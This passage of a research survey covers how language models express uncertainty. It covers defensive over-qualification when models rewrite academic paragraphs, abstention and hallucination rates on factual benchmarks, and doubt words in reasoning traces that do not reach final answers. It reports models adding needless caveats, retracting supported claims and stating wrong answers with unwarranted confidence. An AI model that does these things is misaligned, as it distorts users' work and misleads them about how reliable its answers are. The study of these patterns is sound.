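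A direct test would give the same reviewers, under the same instructions, two copies of each paper, one with vague hedges added and the other with specific limitations added. If the explanation above is right, the hedges would lower a paper's score and the limitations would raise it. An assistant trained on such ratings would then learn to avoid "perhaps" and to add more and more statements about what its evidence does not establish.

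## Differences between model families and versions

Recent GPT models add statements about what their evidence does not establish, at least when a user asks them to check the claims in a text. Models from Anthropic and DeepSeek rarely do this when given the same request. Developers' models therefore differ in how much confidence they express, but the differences may last only a version or two. In November 2025, for example, Google's leading models nearly always guessed when they lacked the answer to a factual question. A year later, the company's leading models were among the most likely to decline.

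Model families look more alike on broader measures, such as character traits. Jo (2026) tested which traits the leading models express and found that they converge, even on traits they rarely show. But two models with similar traits can still treat a scientific claim very differently.

### Defensive writing

Liao and colleagues made the closest comparison of versions, using 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. All the papers had appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had influenced the originals. The researchers gave eight GPT versions and four models from other developers one paragraph at a time, with a note on where in the paper it belonged, and asked each model to revise it to hold up under peer review.

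The study's main measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, meaning limitations or doubts that have no support in the material the writer received. For example, if a paragraph reads "Our parser beats the baseline because it reads longer passages, though it runs more slowly," a rewrite that mentions the slower speed isn't penalized, but one that adds "The comparison alone cannot show that longer passages are the cause" contains an ungrounded qualification. The added sentence may still be good science, since the measure only records whether the original paragraph supports it.

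That sentence also retracts the authors' explanation, and the study tracks retraction separately from softening. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed 482 claims in the originals and judged how each rewrite treated them. A rewrite softens a claim if it words it more weakly or limits it to the tested settings, and retracts a claim if it presents the original claim as false or unproven.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, all paragraphs | Same, result paragraphs only | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
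|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
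| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original paragraphs average 128 words. At that length, GPT-6 Astra's result paragraphs would contain about 1.7 ungrounded qualifications each, while the authors wrote about one in every 20 paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra retracted 38 of the 482 claims and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted two.

GPT models have softened more claims since GPT-5.2, but they didn't often retract claims until GPT-6 Astra. In paragraphs that discuss what the results mean, xAI's Grok 4.7 added about as many qualifications as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (0.54 and 0.55 per 100 words).

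Reasoning settings could explain some of the gap between developers. In this comparison, GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. But in a later test with extended thinking on and nearly the same request, Claude Opus 5.5 reached only 0.11, compared with 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers also had the models write paragraphs using only a list of a paper's methods and results, with a prompt that did not mention review. GPT-5.5's rate in result paragraphs fell to 0.06, but GPT-6 Astra's was still 0.52, and every discussion paragraph it wrote contained at least one ungrounded qualification. The lists included unfavorable results, so GPT-6 Astra had real limitations to report and didn't need to add ungrounded ones.

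### What triggers the qualifications

The effect disappeared when the request was only to polish a paragraph. All 12 models stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, close to the 0.04 in the original paragraphs. Liao and colleagues then varied the wording of the request for six of the models. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra handled the original claims.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
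|---|---|---|
| Polish (three versions) | 7–11% | 0–0.2% |
| Maximize the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Be scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |

Naming a reviewer's concerns in the request had the strongest effect, leading even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to add qualifications. Asking for acceptance had a much weaker effect, although a paper has to satisfy its reviewers to be accepted. The researchers conclude that expected criticism influences models more than the goal of publication does.

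When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many qualifications as they did for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many. Expected criticism therefore can't fully explain the added qualifications. Any request to check the claims seems to produce most of them. An author who wants only better English is therefore better off asking for polishing, since "make this accurate" is likely to change the argument too.

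In another experiment, four models each reviewed a paragraph, revised it in response to their own review, then repeated the process twice. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25% of the original claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18%, GPT-5.5 11% and Claude Opus 5.5 1%. One paper's statement that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

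The models had to answer criticism without new experiments or analyses, which forced them to weaken some claims, so the difference between models is more informative than the weakening itself. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications, but it still asserted most of the claims it qualified.

### Whether the caution was warranted

GPT-6 Astra rewrote single paragraphs without access to the rest of the paper, so two PhD students checked its changes against the full papers. They judged 58 claims from the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns, without knowing which model had written them. Both found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. For the rest, they disagreed or chose another label.

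The retractions held up better than the changes overall. Both students counted 18 changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. None of the 18 involved a claim that both students thought the paper supported. Eight involved claims that the paper's results contradicted or supported only in a weaker form, and another eight involved the paper's explanation of a result, which experiments often don't settle. GPT-6 Astra may have learned that such explanations tend to be overstated, in which case these retractions were good guesses about papers it hadn't read.

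GPT-6 Astra also guessed wrong in places. One paper found that the journal *eLife* simplifies its lay summaries more than another source does, and readability scores confirm this. The model wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The added qualifications did worse than GPT-6 Astra's retractions, which mostly corrected the authors. The students checked 60 qualifications, 36 of them by GPT-6 Astra. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

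The exact retraction rates are uncertain. The automated tracker marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, while both students saw a retraction in only 18. Two other language models that repeated part of the tracking also disagreed with the tracker about which claims had been retracted, although both ranked GPT-6 Astra first. The count of ungrounded qualifications is more reliable. The coder caught 97% of the qualifications planted in test paragraphs and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and grounded limitations.

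### Reviewers and readers

AI reviewers preferred defensive rewrites, which addressed a reviewer's concerns, to polished ones. For GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, the overall score rose by 1.22 points out of 10 and the soundness score by 1.84. The reviewers criticized its defensive rewrites for excessive hedging about five times as often as its polished ones, but the rewrites they criticized this way still scored higher on average than the polished ones.

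Another model then deleted only the qualifications, and the overall score fell by 0.82. The score still fell by 0.41 when the deletions removed less than 15% of the words, so the shorter length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Four PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs, and each student saw only one version of each paragraph. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the defensive versions lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). They also thought the authors sounded less certain in the defensive versions (3.38 against 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 5). The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, which suggests the questions were too easy to detect a loss of understanding.

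Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and the defensive versions differed from the polished ones in more than their caveats. The study covers only English computer science papers, with one output per model for each paragraph. The same models might produce different results with writing in other fields, such as chemistry or law.

### Reducing the habit

Defensive writing also appears outside academic papers. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. One draft included a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. In the report, the model added that delivering the technology alone would not demonstrate that the project had met its objectives, although nobody had claimed it would. A second model counted 59 additions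 of this kind across the 25 reports.

| Method | Defensive additions | Unsupported facts | Draft's claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

A plain ban removed most of the defensive additions, but the reports then contained 51 facts that the drafts didn't support. A ban can also change the form of a caveat but not its content. In the processing-time report, the denial became a recommendation to assess delivery "against operational improvements as well as completion of the technology".

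Chang's system uses three agents. A reviewer lists possible questions about the draft, and a filter estimates which of them an ordinary reader would raise. The writer then starts with a fresh context and sees only the approved questions. In an earlier attempt, the writer received every objection with its estimated probability and was told to ignore the unlikely ones, but an objection rated at 10% still appeared in the report.

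A much simpler method did just as well in the same study. Chang told the writer in one sentence that it did "not need to consider any doubts or claims" missing from the original draft. This left one defensive addition and kept 487 of the drafts' 509 claims, or 96%. The three-agent system can still answer useful objections, which that sentence rules out. Both results come from the drafts that Chang used to develop the instructions, and one language model did all the grading, so they need testing on new material with human judges.

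### How often models decline to answer

Models can be cautious by declining to answer as well as by adding caveats. The broadest recent figures on abstention come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Unlike most tests, it penalizes a wrong answer more than an abstention. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering "I don't know" neither raises nor lowers it.

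The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, where the rest are abstentions and partly right answers. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know has a rate near 100%, however rarely that happens. The rate follows from the two main scores:

hallucination rate = (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy)

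Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on version 1.1 of the test, from autumn 2026. The model therefore answered 22% of the questions wrongly and left 10% without a full answer, so its hallucination rate is 22 / 32, or about 69%.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Its early rows draw on launch results from Artificial Analysis (2025) and on The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the spring 2026 rows combine two later sets of results from Artificial Analysis and its model listings. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

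| Model | Period | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

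In late 2025, Anthropic's models were the cautious ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at just over 25%, and in a separate test by Google, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes these abstentions as hedging. A year later, the positions had reversed. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one.

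In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from the test that had become too easy. This probably has little effect on the comparison, because the hallucination rate ignores correct answers, and most of the removed answers were correct. Claude Fable 5.1's scores from about September 2026, before the change, imply a rate of 73%, close to the later 69%.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose and then fell. The Decoder gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 81%, but this can't be right if its other figures are. GPT-5.1 had an accuracy of 39% and a net score slightly above zero, so it got at most 39% of questions wrong, which is 64% of those it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and an accuracy of at most 65%, since it was not among the top three, so its rate was no higher than about 60%.

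A higher hallucination rate doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.1, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much, either. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that could reach that figure by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer.

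### Confident errors in models that abstain

None of these figures measure how a model words the answers it gives. The categories are right, wrong, partly right and not attempted, so "I think it's Dar es Salaam" and "It's definitely Dar es Salaam" presumably both count as wrong. A developer who trains for a high net score therefore has a reason to make a model decline more often, but not to make it hedge.

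Abstention also tends to remove the errors that a model was already unsure about. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions like those in the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. A model trained this way can learn to detect when its answers are split between options, yet miss errors that it makes consistently.

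Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. On 25 of the others, it would give a different answer each time it was asked, and on the remaining 15 it would always give the same wrong answer. If it learns to decline whenever its answers vary, it will decline 25 questions and make only 15 errors, down from 40. But it appears surest of those 15 answers, so it will probably state them all plainly, and users won't be able to identify the errors from the wording.

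### Published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. The February 2025 version adds a rule of thumb that a model should mention its uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

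Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where it matters and convey exactly as much confidence as it has. In this report's terms, that is faithfulness. The constitution also calls for calibration, meaning that Claude's confidence should fit the evidence, and it treats needless caveats and warnings as a fault.

The two sets of rules are similar, but the models' measured behavior differs, so the rules are a poor guide to how a given version will write. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions and a partial answer or none to only 6%, although the Model Spec ranks not answering above any wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra's redundant qualifications also fit the rule of thumb badly, because a caveat that adds no information can't affect what readers do. However, the users in that experiment had asked for text that would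 survive review, and AI reviewers did score the text higher.

Claude Opus 5.5 added few needless caveats under the default request, in line with the constitution. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions wrong. That would be compatible with the rule on conveying confidence if the model had hedged its doubtful answers, but the benchmark doesn't record hedges, so it is harder to judge whether the model follows the rule.

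Abstention rates can change suddenly from one model to the next. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model, includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same (24% and 22%), so the newer model made fewer errors because it declined far more often. These results don't measure how it worded its remaining errors.

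### Why the style changes

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model seemed colder, as Jo recounts. Informal tests have also found changes in caution. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a self-published comparison, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro opened its answers with context and caveats, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as direct as Claude Opus 4.6. A forum post, *Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models*, reports less hedging and formality in newer models generally. Both sources are weak evidence, but their findings don't necessarily conflict with the rise in defensive writing at OpenAI, since a model can be more direct in chat while adding more caveats to scientific papers.

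Several causes could produce such shifts. Reward models that penalize hedges would push a model toward plain statements, while AI raters that favor answers with stated limitations would push it toward defensive writing. Tests that subtract points for wrong answers encourage abstention. A developer might also train a model to avoid overclaiming, and that training could carry over to other people's claims.

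More reasoning is another possible explanation, because a model that first writes out possible objections may then answer them in the text. But turning reasoning on can't by itself explain the results of Liao and colleagues, because GPT-5.1 had a rate of 0.07 and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 0.94, though both ran with high reasoning effort. The newer model may still reason for longer at the same setting.

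Outsiders can't separate these causes by looking at finished models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so all three changed together. Zhou and colleagues could trace the shift in GPT-3 to a particular stage because they had versions from before and after preference training. A similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra would need its base model and the version from each later training stage to revise the same 77 paragraphs under the same requests.

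## Doubt in reasoning traces and confidence in final answers

A reasoning model can express a lot of doubt while it works on a question and none when it answers. Suppose someone asks whether Rome or New York is farther north, and the model writes this invented trace:

> New York has colder winters, so it's probably farther north. Wait, maybe that's only the ocean currents. Rome is at 42 degrees, I think, and New York is perhaps at 41. Wait, maybe I have those the wrong way round. Let me check. Naples is level with New York, and Rome is north of Naples. So it's Rome.

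The trace contains five hedges, but the final answer, "Rome is farther north than New York", has none. That is reasonable because the comparison with Naples settled the question. If the trace had ended "I can't work this out, so I'll go with Rome", the same answer would have been a guess stated as fact.

Users often can't tell these cases apart, because many products hide the trace or show only a summary. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) examined hedges in full traces from four open models, but only the providers' summaries were available for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 35% of the summaries contained no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces. Summarizing probably removes some hedges, but the summaries and full traces come from different models, so the comparison can't show how many.

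Researchers have asked whether doubt words in a reasoning trace predict errors, whether they match the model's intrinsic confidence, and whether the final answer expresses the same doubt. The evidence is strongest on the first question and weakest on the third.

### Hedges and checks as signs of error

Pandey and colleagues count the hedges in a trace and also its checking phrases, such as "let me verify", which suggest that the model is doing something about its doubt. They combine the counts into a hedge-to-verify ratio:

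ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1)

The trace about Rome has five hedges and one checking phrase, so its ratio is 5 / (1 + 1) = 2.5. Without "Let me check", the ratio would be 5. A higher ratio should mean that more doubt remains unresolved.

Models differ in how they express doubt, so the researchers built a separate list of markers for each one. They first asked four language models, five times each, for words people use when unsure and words people use when checking an answer. From the words that came up consistently, they chose ten of each kind. The hedges included "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", and the checking words included "recheck" and "prove".

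Next, they took 90 traces from the model under study and extracted every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. A program converted each phrase *g* into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the averages for the two starting lists:

score(*g*) = similarity to checking words − similarity to hedges

The researchers put phrases with a clearly positive score on the model's checking list and phrases with a clearly negative score on its hedge list, and discarded the rest. This step doesn't require knowing which answers were right.

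They tested the method on 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions in science, logic and other subjects. Traces without any hedges led to the right answer 96.1% of the time.

| Model | Text available | Traces without hedges | Right when there were no hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 10% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 26% | 97% |
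| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 51% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 1% | 57% (4 of 7) |

The models answered about 80% of all the questions correctly. About 95% of the wrong answers had a hedge somewhere in the trace or summary, but so did about 70% of the right ones. Based on the published figures, answers with at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time, so a single hedge was only weak evidence of an error. The absence of any hedge was much stronger evidence that the answer was right.

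One of the researchers rechecked the 54 wrong answers from traces without hedges, attributing 30 to faulty grading or answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions. The other eight were clear errors, and the models' average stated confidence in them was 98%. The recheck would raise accuracy for traces without hedges to 99.4%, but this figure isn't comparable with the 75% because nobody rechecked the errors in the other traces.

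The ratio separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the confidence that models stated as a percentage. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.79, which beat a method based on ten repeated samples (0.74). Combining stated confidence with trace length reached 0.78, and the difference between the two combinations could be due to chance.

The ratio depends heavily on the marker lists. When the researchers loosened or tightened the cutoffs for including phrases by up to half, its AUROC varied by 12.6 percentage points. The ratio also counts "let me verify" the same whether the model then redoes the calculation or only repeats its answer. Real checking does seem to matter, though. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that models verify individual steps 71% less in traces that lead to wrong answers.

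### Doubt or difficulty?

Earlier work on mathematics found an even closer link between doubt words and errors. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected confident expressions, such as "So, no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", from the traces of four open models on competition problems. The models were right 80% to 98% of the time when confident expressions outnumbered uncertain ones, and all four were wrong every time when uncertain expressions were more common.

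The researchers also tracked how often confident and uncertain expressions appeared over the course of each trace. In traces that led to right answers, confident expressions became more common at an increasing rate. In the other traces, uncertain expressions remained more common than confident ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the balance between the two was already a good predictor of whether the answer would be right after the first 2% of the trace.

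Uncertain traces are unlikely to always lead to wrong answers in general, since hedged traces often led to right answers in the multiple-choice tests. The studies also classified traces differently. Pandey and colleagues counted a trace as hedged if it contained at least one hedge, while Zhang and colleagues required doubt to outweigh confidence. Zhang and colleagues also counted "I think it's correct" as a confident expression, although many lists would treat "I think" as a hedge.

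Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, found that words expressing doubt were more informative than confident ones, so errors were easier to predict than correct answers. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) and *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also report more tentative language in wrong responses.

These patterns may mostly reflect how hard the questions are. Models write more doubt words on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so the words could predict errors without revealing anything about a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this. A simple classifier could predict success with about 97% to 99% accuracy from a model's internal activations at the end of the question, before the model had written any of the trace. They warn that the classifier may partly detect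 difficulty.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers a better test because it controlled for differences between questions, between models and in trace length. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong traces still had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of tasks, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but could be due to chance. Hedges therefore seem to carry some information beyond the difficulty of the question, at least on some tasks.

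Uncertainty in the token probabilities follows a similar pattern. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues measured it at every token in traces by five small models in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026). They summarized each trace by its average uncertainty early, midway and late, and by how evenly it fell. In traces that led to right answers, uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly. On school math problems, these summaries predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and up to 0.801 when they covered only the first 300 tokens. On logic problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the largest model to near chance for two of the smallest.

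None of this makes the trace a reliable account of how the model got its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 counting-task traces that ended in a wrong number. In 434 of them, the number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces contained no arithmetic, and others contradicted the answer that followed. Doubt words can be a useful statistical signal even if they don't describe the computation behind the answer.

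### Whether the trace matches the model's confidence

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording of a reasoning trace faithfully reflects the model's intrinsic confidence. They tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, and QwQ-32B. The five datasets covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level questions in many fields (SuperGPQA), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), law (LegalBench) and puzzles told as stories (MuSR).

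The researchers compared the decisiveness of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence:

- DeepConf looks at the five likeliest tokens at each position. Confidence is high when one of them is far likelier than the others.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) uses the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. It gives the current step a weight of 40% and the confidence carried over from earlier steps a weight of 60%.
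- Sampling restarts the model from the same point ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

The table shows the averages for DeepSeek-R1-8B with an ordinary prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | DeepConf | RCC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 76.2% | 0.666 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.746 |
| MuSR | 63.9% | 0.666 | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.612 |
| AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
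| SuperGPQA | 40.4% | 0.741 | 0.843 | 0.753 | 0.663 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.653 |

The model's accuracy fell from 62.8% on AIME to 6.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.834 to 0.680. It was slightly more decisive on Humanity's Last Exam than on LegalBench, where it answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. The confidence estimates also stayed fairly high, so the decisiveness of the wording was closer to the model's confidence than to its accuracy.

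Some of this firmness may be justified, because decisiveness here is averaged over the steps of the trace, while accuracy is measured only on the final answer. A trace can contain twenty correct steps, all stated plainly, and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong.

How faithful the wording looks depends on the confidence estimate. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling. Gani and colleagues point out that DeepConf follows the local wording of the trace. After "wait, maybe", many continuations are plausible, so the phrase itself could lower the DeepConf score. Part of the higher correlation may therefore come from how DeepConf measures confidence. Sampling partly avoids this problem by checking whether the content of a step stays the same.

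The clearest evidence that doubt words can be a habit comes from comparing models before and after reasoning training. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with versions that other researchers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training, while both estimates of its confidence, DeepConf and RCC, rose by about 0.05. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its DeepConf score fell by only 0.09 and its RCC score rose slightly. After training, the models wrote with more hesitation and self-correction without a corresponding drop in estimated confidence.

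This is consistent with the finding that doubt words predict errors. Training can raise the number of hedges in all of a model's traces, and the model may still write more of them when it is about to make a mistake. But because training can change the number of hedges, a raw count of "wait" and "maybe" is a poor way to compare the uncertainty of two models.

Gani and colleagues tried instructions to express confidence accurately, including one that had worked well on models without reasoning, but average faithfulness hardly changed.

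### Whether the doubt reaches the answer

Few studies compare the doubt in a trace with the wording of its final answer. The most direct evidence comes from *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which tests models that can interpret video on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In a typical pair, one video shows where a ball lands, while the other ends before the landing or hides it behind a wall. The right response to the second video is to say that the outcome is unclear.

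The researchers took about 100 cases per model in which the model had confidently answered an unanswerable question, and checked whether the reasoning trace had expressed doubt. The rate was highest for Qwen3-VL Think, whose traces expressed doubt that the answer left out in 24% of its sampled failures. The rest of its traces expressed no doubt. Usually the models had invented something they couldn't have seen, such as a ball rolling into a particular bin.

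The 24% comes from a sample of failures only, so it is not the share of all doubtful traces that end in a confident answer. The sample leaves out every case where doubt in the trace led the model to say that it couldn't tell. Those cases may be common for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions with reasoning than without, and Pramono and colleagues conclude that it converts doubt into abstention. Qwen3-VL recognized fewer with reasoning, 29% compared with 38% for the version without it.

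Other evidence that doubt in the trace is left out of the final answer is indirect. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, about three-quarters of gpt-oss-120b's traces contained a hedge. In a test by Sadi and colleagues that included the same model, most of the wrong final answers had no hedge. But the two studies used different questions, and many hedges in a trace concern a step that the model later corrects.

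A proper test would look only at doubt that remains at the end of the trace. One example in the paper by Zhang and colleagues ends with "I'm not 100% sure, but given the time I've spent" and then a number. Researchers could collect many such endings and count how often the final answer hedges or abstains. They would also need to let models answer in full sentences. Pandey and colleagues told models to give an option or a short result in a fixed format, with the confidence as a percentage, which left little room for "I think".

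### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether reasoning helps models judge their own answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yoon and colleagues in which "slow thinking" improved the calibration of stated confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models often gave a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer.

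Both results could be true, because a model that reasons may be better calibrated than one that doesn't, while reasoning beyond some point adds more confidence than accuracy. The comparison of wrong answers also has a selection problem. Longer reasoning corrects some mistakes, and those are probably the ones the model was least sure of. The mistakes that remain would then have higher average confidence even if the model's confidence in each of them hadn't changed.

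In a March 2026 study, Welch and colleagues explain how reasoning can inflate one kind of confidence. They tested models that answer questions about images and measured how well several confidence estimates ranked right answers above wrong ones. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual math problems.

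| Confidence estimate | No reasoning | Asked to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

In the model trained to reason, token probabilities became almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. The trace usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final one, so the final answer's tokens are easy to predict whether or not they are right. In the trace about Rome, "So it's Rome" makes "Rome" nearly certain to appear in the answer.

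To test this explanation, the researchers masked every mention of the answer in the traces and recalculated the probabilities. On a set of general questions about images, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) also reports that uncertainty collapses at the final answer. The trace still predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.759 for GLM models and 0.647 for Qwen models.

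This inflation affects probabilities that users don't see. When Welch and colleagues asked the models whether their answers were correct, reasoning didn't systematically raise their confidence. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes answers sound surer. The inflation matters more to developers who want to choose hedges automatically, because a reasoning model will seem sure of nearly everything if they base the hedge on the probability of its final answer. Agreement among repeated answers works better, but requires running the model several times.

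A model can also reread the trace before it states its confidence. Mei and colleagues gave a model's trace to a second run of the same model and asked it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

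## How hedging varies by subject

A model that drops every doubt from its answer about Rome and New York may still end a medical answer with "please see a doctor". Assistants express caution in several forms, and the mix changes with the subject. Suppose someone with arthritis asks whether to have keyhole surgery on a knee. The answer could contain any of these:

| Form of caution | Example |
|---|---|
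| Hedge on a claim | "Surgery probably won't do much for the pain." |
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor." |
| Referral | "Talk to your surgeon before you decide." |
| Several sides | "Some patients want to try everything, while others would rather avoid an operation." |

Unlike disclaimers, referrals and lists of opposing views, hedges indicate how reliable a claim is. A referral can follow a completely firm statement, and a list of opposing views can contain no hedges. Most studies of particular subjects count disclaimers, referrals or balance, and few count hedges. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined a separate case, how 16 models word their refusals, and found no hedges.

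### Medical disclaimers since 2022

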